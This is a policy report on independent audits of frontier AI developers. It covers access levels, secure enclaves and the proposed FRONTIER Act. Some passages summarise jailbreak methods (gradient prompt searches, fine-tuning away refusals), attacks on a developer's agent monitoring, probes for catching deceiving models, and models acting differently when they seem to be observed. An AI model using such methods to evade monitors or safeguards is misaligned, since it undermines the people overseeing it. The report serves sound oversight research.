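# Licensed outside auditors for frontier AI companies: access, independence and public opinion

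## What an outside audit of an AI company is

In an outside audit of an AI company, people independent of the company check whether its systems and conduct meet a stated standard. This report covers audits of frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These firms usually release a new model with a system card, which describes what the model can do and which risks the company found in it. Many developers have also written a safety framework, which sets out their own rules for identifying and limiting severe risks. Customers, insurers and legislators have to decide how much of the information in these documents to believe.

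People outside an AI company have little evidence to judge it by. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why publishing more would only partly help. First, much of the evidence is confidential, and some of it should be, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon is itself dangerous. Second, interpreting the evidence takes expertise. A test score means little to someone who does not know the exact conditions of the test, or whether the company left out less flattering results. The developer has the evidence and the experts, but it also has a release date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

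Financial auditors have long read company books that shareholders never see and published an opinion on them. Proposals for similar audits of AI companies go back years, but they became urgent in 2026, when AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, attacked real business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking skills. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent outside audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. However, Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

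### Audit, evaluation, certification, inspection

People use these four words loosely in AI policy, and each of them promises something different.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary kept by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. The auditor must know the requirements before starting in order to tell which information is relevant. Brundage and colleagues use a similar definition and add that an auditor of frontier AI needs deep access to non-public information.

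An evaluation needs neither. It is any activity that measures or describes what a model or a company is like. An evaluator may report that a model completed a certain share of a set of hacking tasks and leave it to others to say whether that share is too high.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and people began to describe this as auditing. In 2024 METR published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, asking readers not to regard either model as "audited". METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the decision to release the models. METR's access was also too limited. It could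 not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* criticises specialist papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, for conflating the production of evidence with the assessment of risk. Someone who tries to break into a company's network produces one piece of evidence. Weighing all the evidence and saying how large the risk is is a different job, and there may be little gain in having one organisation do both. That seems right as a matter of logic. Because the jobs are different, a developer can invite in any number of testers without anybody giving an overall verdict.

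The word "assurance" adds to the confusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks on the technology and "assurance" for checks on both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A company that announces "third-party assurance" may therefore mean either more or much less than an audit.

Certification is narrower than any of these. ISO/IEC defines it as a statement by an independent third party that something has met the requirements. Companies already obtain certificates for their management systems, and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) includes the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 among its examples. A good audit may find that a company falls short, but a company receives a certificate only if it meets the requirements. Certificates also suit things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion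 about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding.

In standards terminology, inspection means examining something and determining whether it conforms to requirements. The definition doesn't specify who does the examining. Most people know government inspections from restaurant kitchens. Officials come because the law requires them to, the owner cannot refuse, and a bad result has legal consequences. Government inspections differ from other kinds because they are compulsory, and most outside checks on AI companies so far have not been.

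### What there is to audit

The most familiar kind of outside check examines a single model. On 22 September 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By the definitions above, this is an evaluation, though it could form part of an audit. Model testing is concrete, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks and varied only who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that this changed the models' behaviour. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

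An auditor can also examine the company's practices, including who may use unreleased models, how staff monitor the AI agents working inside the firm, and how well the company guards its models against theft. Testing a finished model from outside reveals none of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a smaller example from March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

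The last object is compliance with the developer's own safety framework. The auditor checks whether the company kept its written commitments and whether the evidence supports its claims about risk. METR (2026) is a good example of the second check. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed the argument with access to non-public material and, in the original version of its review, concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. The risk itself could still be low, but an outsider working only from public documents could not have judged the argument with the same authority.

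The weakness of auditing a company against its own rules is that the company wrote them. If a developer claims only that it "thought about safety", an auditor can confirm this without anyone learning anything useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also measure developers against the law and industry best practice.

### Three arrangements

In most of the work described so far, the developer chooses the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that participation was voluntary and came mostly from a few developers, with terms usually set in confidential contracts. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry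 body, says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to be informative. Regular evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with both, and with two other groups, in November 2026.

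A check that the company wants can have an advantage over one that the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment merely satisfies a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. But a check that the company wants may not be independent. The ISO/IEC vocabulary classes the work of an outside body that acts on a company's behalf and under its control as "first-party", the same category as the company checking itself. Whether an evaluator under contract to the developer falls into that category depends on the terms of the contract, which outsiders can rarely read.

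In the second arrangement, private auditors carry out the audits and the government decides who may be an auditor. It sets conditions of competence and independence, grants a licence or some other official recognition, and can take it away. American proposals often call such an auditor an independent verification organization, or IVO. Fathom, a US nonprofit, campaigns for this model and commissions surveys about it.

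Brundage and colleagues make the best case for having private auditors do the work under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, while in a purely private market nobody punishes a careless auditor. Splitting the work also keeps any one institution from holding all the power over AI and makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Fathom, so they have a stake in the question. They also supply the main evidence against their own case. Enron and Wirecard both had professional auditors, and the paper treats their collapse as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That warning applies to frontier AI because the industry has only a few large companies to audit.

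Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, says outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless other tools back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Licensing an auditor does not oblige the developer to fix what the auditor finds.

In the third arrangement, a government agency tests the models itself, without a private auditor. Two agencies already do this: the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems which the developers then fixed. An agency has no client to keep happy, but it does face the shortage of specialists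 just described. Where developers give it access voluntarily, it too depends on their goodwill.

Government testing and third-party evaluation can coexist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a government testing network whose members include Britain and the United States, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

### Four questions to ask of every case

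A demanding contract with an evaluator the company chose may reveal more than a weak licensing law, so the type of arrangement alone doesn't show how strong the check is. The following questions help assess how strong a check is, and they apply equally to a bill, a contract and an inquiry after an accident.

1. What does the auditor see? The possibilities run from typing prompts into a finished product to reading internal documents and questioning staff. Volume is no substitute for the right kind of access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

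2. Who selects the auditor? Before the financial crisis of 2008, sellers of bonds could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warned Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditing could repeat the mistake. The question extends to individuals. Under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 the company in many cases approves each member of the outside research teams, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

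3. Who pays? Money from the developer is the plain case of a conflict of interest, but payment can take other forms. METR lives mainly on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, yet it makes use of "significant free tokens" from them, that is, free use of their models. Access itself works as a kind of payment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

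4. Who controls publication? METR's early work on GPT-4 stayed under a non-disclosure agreement; two years after its correction it could publish an unfavourable review of Anthropic's reasoning. Many agreements fall in between and give the developer a redaction right, a contractual power to remove stated kinds of information before a report appears. Some such power is reasonable, because a report that explained how to exploit a model's weaknesses would do harm. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* draws the line between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment, and proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement with the company.

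## How much an auditor needs to see

The simplest way to test a model is to send it a prompt and read the answer. Engineers call this black-box access, because the tester learns nothing about how the model produced the answer. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, developers of leading models had offered outside auditors little more than this and some summary documents. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody could do a rigorous audit with so little access, and later proposals for auditors' access build on their paper.

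### Looking inside the model

A language model passes text through many layers of computation and ends with a probability for each possible next word. An auditor with white-box access can inspect all of this, including the weights (the billions of numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the intermediate results in each layer) and the gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output). The auditor can also fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything between this and black-box access, which only lets the auditor send inputs and read the outputs. For example, a grey-box auditor might see the probabilities but not the weights.

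Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so their results depend on how well they guess which ones matter. They can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but they can't prove that none exists. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can use an algorithm to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. Some of the prompts that work look like gibberish that a human tester would probably never think of. Fine-tuning can also reveal dangerous knowledge that developers have trained a model to withhold. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training.

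They also give an example of what activations can add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Without access to activations, the auditor can only compare answers; with access, the auditor can check whether the activations differ at all according to the politics the user has revealed. If they don't, the model has no basis for treating the two users differently. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect.

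Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access. They argued that its results reflect how the system behaves in use, that it works whatever the model's design, and that it carries less risk than deeper access. They called it the minimum for an informative audit. That is compatible with Casper's view that black-box access is insufficient, but it leaves open when an auditor needs more.

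### Trading access for data and computing power

Cen returned to that question two years later in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model and whether more queries or computing power could substitute for it.

In their framework, an auditor wants to know a property ψ of a model, such as how differently it treats two groups of people. The auditor collects information S from the model and feeds it to a probe h, a small neural network that produces an estimate h(S) of ψ. Three numbers describe the auditor's resources, r = (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is how far into the model the auditor can see, counting from the output inwards, n is the number of queries, and p is the number of parameters in the probe, which stands in for computing power. The researchers train probes for every combination of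 resources and score them on examples kept out of training. P(r) is the best score that any probe design achieves with resources r.

A level curve joins all the combinations of resources with the same P(r). If one curve includes both a combination with much access and little data and one with little access and much data, the auditor can trade access for data. If the curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, adding more of that resource does not change P(r). There is no formula for the exchange rate between resources, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that a clean one exists across different audits. P(r) is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a cleverer method might do better with the same resources.

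The first of their three tasks was to estimate a fairness gap, Δ = |E₁[f(x)] − E₀[f(x)]|, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and measured the average error of the probe's estimate. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already has.

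In the second task, the developer cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.

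The third task is the closest to frontier AI. The probe had to detect lies by four publicly downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which the experimenters had told either to deceive or to answer truthfully. On the same score, probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers (the layers between input and output). With access to the last hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

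These results support Casper's claim that some inside access matters, but they suggest that an auditor may need much less than full access. They give less support to the idea of an exchange rate. In the lie-detection task, extra data did not make up for missing access on average, though it could for one of the four models. "Compute" here means only the size of the probe, so the finding that it matters little doesn't cover an auditor who needs computing power to run long tests of an AI agent. The level curves plot the best of 64 runs, chosen using the test data itself, which inflates the scores.

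Goyal and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested the trained probes on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model changes its answer after a user states a harmful intention, two of the models' probes did no better than chance. More access sometimes made the probes perform worse, perhaps because they had learned peculiarities of the training lies. An auditor who can read a model's activations may therefore be confident in a wrong conclusion.

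### Looking beyond the model

A model's activations don't show how the company behaves, so auditors also need what Casper and colleagues called outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, documents and internal test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats such information as a separate dimension of access and adds time as a third. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, evaluators mostly run tests they already have, and they can rarely repeat one that went wrong.

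Brundage and colleagues propose the most extensive access. Their definition of an audit requires deep access, both to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want the audit to cover the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction error, where a finding is true of one part but misleading about the rest. For example, an auditor may approve the flagship model while staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions, or the company may loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm once a developer connects it to other tools. The public product may be secure while thieves can steal the weights through the training infrastructure and run the model without any safeguards.

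Their list of what a company could open to an auditor is correspondingly long:

- For the model, it includes the version on sale, a version with minimal safeguards, the right to fine-tune, activations and weights.
- For the system around the model, it includes design documents, earlier test results, monitoring tools, logs and records of how the company used its computing power.
- Governance sources include board minutes, emails approving a release, organisation charts, signed statements by managers, and interviews with executives and staff.
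- Operational sources include sitting in on meetings and following a procedure from start to finish to see whether people do what the manual describes.

The last items on the list are user complaints, letters from outside researchers and public documents. How much of this an auditor needs to see depends on how sure the audience wants to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this.

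| Level | Time | What the auditor examines | Example of a conclusion | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, with filters on or off; some documents; a few interviews | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
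| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; full safety documentation; past incidents; staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
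| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; tests of the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is lying. At AAL-3, the auditor looks for concealment, and at AAL-4, the auditor expects it. Brundage and colleagues borrow the AAL-4 standard from arms control, for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

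The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI companies and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would become practicable by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 could follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The 2027 dates seem optimistic, since the paper also describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

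The terms for levels of access are not yet standardized. AAL-1 access is officially "black-box", yet it includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which the paper's own glossary counts as grey-box. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of what the auditor could do.

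### One claim at different depths

Suppose a developer claims that its product's three safeguards block requests for help with making a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, one filter screens each prompt before it reaches the model, and another screens each answer before it reaches the user.

An auditor with plain black-box access might try 3,000 attacks and find that none succeeds. If these were a random sample of all attacks, standard statistics would put the success rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose at random. They look for a prompt that works, and may share it. So the result shows only that the attacks the auditor thought of failed. The auditor still doesn't know which safeguard stopped them, or whether the model had any dangerous knowledge to reveal.

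Both questions become easier if the auditor can switch the filters off and use a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version can't give useful help with harmful tasks, even after a serious effort to extract it, the danger is small with or without the filters. If it can, the product's safety depends on its safeguards.

With grey-box access, the auditor can see how each filter classified each prompt and answer, and learn which filter caught an attack and which one missed it. Word probabilities can reveal a dangerous answer that the model would give only once in many thousands of attempts. Fine-tuning the model shows how easily its refusals can be removed, which matters if customers can fine-tune it or someone steals it.

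White-box access lets the auditor run gradient searches against the model and attack each filter separately. If these attacks fail too, the claim is much stronger, because the auditor had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. Proof would require understanding the model's computations well enough to rule out a failure, which nobody can yet do for a large model.

Even then, the auditor doesn't know whether the safeguards are switched on for everyone. Some customers may have a version with fewer restrictions. Staff may have relaxed a filter because it blocked too many harmless biology questions, or an internal test may have found a way past the safeguards that nobody told the auditor about. To find out, the auditor needs documents, logs and interviews. An AAL-2 auditor would also compare the audited model's statistical behaviour with that of the model on sale, to check that they are the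 same.

Developers have allowed parts of this. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American and British government institutes each evaluated several versions of the company's filters, which it calls safeguard classifiers, and their findings helped the company strengthen them.

### Trade secrets, theft and secure rooms

Developers have good reasons to be wary of deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out some of a model's internal dimensions from the probabilities it returns. Notes on how to get past a filter would be useful to a criminal. An auditor who works for several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. The worst case is theft of the weights, because the thief would have the whole model. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would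 always be better methods than reading source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

One reply to the concern that auditors could leak trade secrets is that employees may be the larger risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This is a fair point about know-how, but it's weaker for model weights, because each additional person with access adds to the risk, however many already have it.

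Auditors rarely need their own copy of a model's weights. A developer can let them run any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents copying, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Such an interface is difficult to design because a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, while certain products of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model. The paper therefore suggests letting developers object to a particular request and have someone else decide.

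The older solution is a secure room, where the auditor works on the developer's premises and machines under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. Brundage and colleagues also cite company mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential files but stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens. These measures need no new technology and suit documents and interviews as well as models.

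But the developer may be able to watch tests that are run in its own building. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, criticise Casper's proposals because they protect only the company's secrets. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the questions leak, the developer can train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means little.

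### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model and the auditor's test questions. It is an area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to. Once both have confirmed the match, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

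OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the arrangement, which was designed to hide the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute. Anthropic could read the code that ran the test, and both organizations had to approve each computation. After setup, the run took less than two hours.

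The trial was tiny, however. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, a public model stood in for Anthropic's own. That model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the biology test used five rows of a public dataset. Neither side had a real secret at stake. On this evidence, Beers and Toner were premature in concluding that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. They acknowledged that the largest models would need significant engineering work.

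Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, report the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, the nonprofit where Brundage works, supplied prompts from a private safety benchmark that no model had processed before. An enclave guarantees secrecy only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, and Google was both the cloud provider and the developer being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the software fingerprint, and some of the model's code was closed to inspection. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the set-up, but it still had to trust Google for part of what the enclave was meant to guarantee.

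The method is also limited by scale. The Gemini test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype, noted that enclaves did not then support several graphics chips at once. Deeper inspection also adds more overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company whose enclave product the test used, reports that the Brussels organisation Pour Demain ran white-box tools inside enclaves with an overhead of 33 to 38%. Trask and colleagues report an overhead below 5% for their own set-up.

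They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Staff time is the developers' remaining objection. Engineers also have to set up access, supervise visitors and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that each audit isn't negotiated from scratch, and one staff member to coordinate it. They infer from companies' willingness to undergo voluntary assessments that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks. But those assessments were mostly shallow, so companies' willingness to undergo them shows little about deeper ones.

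A company that finds an audit too burdensome can still refuse it or reject awkward questions. In every deployment of OpenMined's system that Beers and Toner knew of, the model's owner could veto any question a researcher proposed. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop, to make owners comply with important research they would rather decline.

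## The FRONTIER Act: federal licences for private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill before Congress, would let the federal government decide who may audit the largest AI companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party. Each of those companies would have to open its records to an IVO, a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would have to withdraw the licence if the IVO did its job badly.

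The sponsors say they introduced the bill mainly to protect the public from catastrophic risks and to make AI companies answer to one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### Which companies it covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one would have to publish a report on each new model. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about any critical safety incident, such as theft of the weights or loss of control of a model.

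Only bigger companies would need outside checks. A "large frontier developer" is one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but sees two gaps in these definitions. A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion on research without counting as very large or even large, and would need no outside audit. Officials may also raise the computing threshold but never lower it, although better algorithms could let developers train equally capable models with less computing. King would make passing either the revenue or the spending test enough, and would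 let officials move the threshold in both directions. He would also like the law to cover any model that scores high on an official test of dangerous abilities, regardless of the computing power used to train it.

### The auditor and the IVO

Under the bill, every large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and an outside auditor checks once a year that it does. Very large developers must also retain an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. King compares the auditor to a professor who glances at an essay to check that the student answered the question, and the IVO to one who works through the arguments.

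| | Compliance auditor | Licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| What it judges | Whether the company follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate against catastrophic risk |
| Qualification | Demonstrated competence | Federal licence |
| How often it reports | Once a year | At least every six months |
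| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

The IVO's judgement depends on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Protection against such risks is "acceptable" if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh them, given the probability and size of both.

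This test is lenient if it is applied as a simple comparison of expected benefits and expected damage. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because its expected damage is $100 billion. The bill sets no maximum acceptable risk, and no rules for whose benefits count or how to weigh deaths against money. Two competent IVOs could agree on a model's dangers but reach opposite verdicts because one expects the model to be more useful.

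### Getting a licence and losing it

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licences. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Each applicant would then have to submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe remedies and check that companies apply them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of outside experts could advise on these findings.

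The bill leaves most of the detail on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which must make IVOs disclose their funding sources and examine the independence of their own staff and leaders. The bill itself is stricter about compliance auditors. An auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The bill has no matching clause for IVOs. The developer chooses its own IVO from among the licence holders and would presumably pay it too. A firm whose only customers are AI companies can hardly be independent of the AI industry in the ordinary sense, so a lot depends on how the Under Secretary interprets that phrase.

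The IVO would have broad access. On request, a developer must promptly give it access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. This clearly covers documents and interviews, but there is no mention of model weights or the right to fine-tune a model, so an IVO that wanted them would have to show that it needed them. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report. A compliance auditor has weaker rights, because the developer may forbid it to copy documents or even take notes.

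The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan badly enough to impair its work.
- Something has compromised its independence.
- A model it verified lacks acceptable protection, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.
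- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed in its other duties under the Act.

The main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence. The bill sets no fines for IVOs, and it protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence, so an IVO that was merely careless would owe victims nothing. But without some protection, few firms might enter the market, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them.

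### When the IVO finds a problem

If an IVO reports on 1 March that a company's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate, the company has until 15 March to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary of the original report with a redacted copy.

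The company can redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, its security measures, public safety and a few other interests, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials can see the full version. They, and any state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. The bill doesn't require the company to publish the IVO's opinion of its remedy, or the supplemental report that an IVO must send within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The public might therefore read a reassuring report months after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion.

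The bill is less clear about what happens if the company does too little. A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation if it refuses access, fails to report, misleads the government or breaks its own safety framework. That is about a fifth of daily revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, and about 2% for one ten times larger. But there is no fine for keeping a framework that the IVO considers inadequate. The Under Secretary might close this gap by regulation, since the rules must set minimum requirements for frameworks and specify when corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, a company with an ambitious framework could be at greater risk of a fine than one that promised little.

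Supporters and critics have both noticed the problem. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers themselves would weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, despite their strong incentive to release it. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The government has much greater powers when a catastrophe is imminent. An IVO that finds such a danger must report it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Both kinds of order also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, later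 models trained largely on its outputs. Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience carries up to ten years in prison.

This section of the bill would also bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

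### State laws

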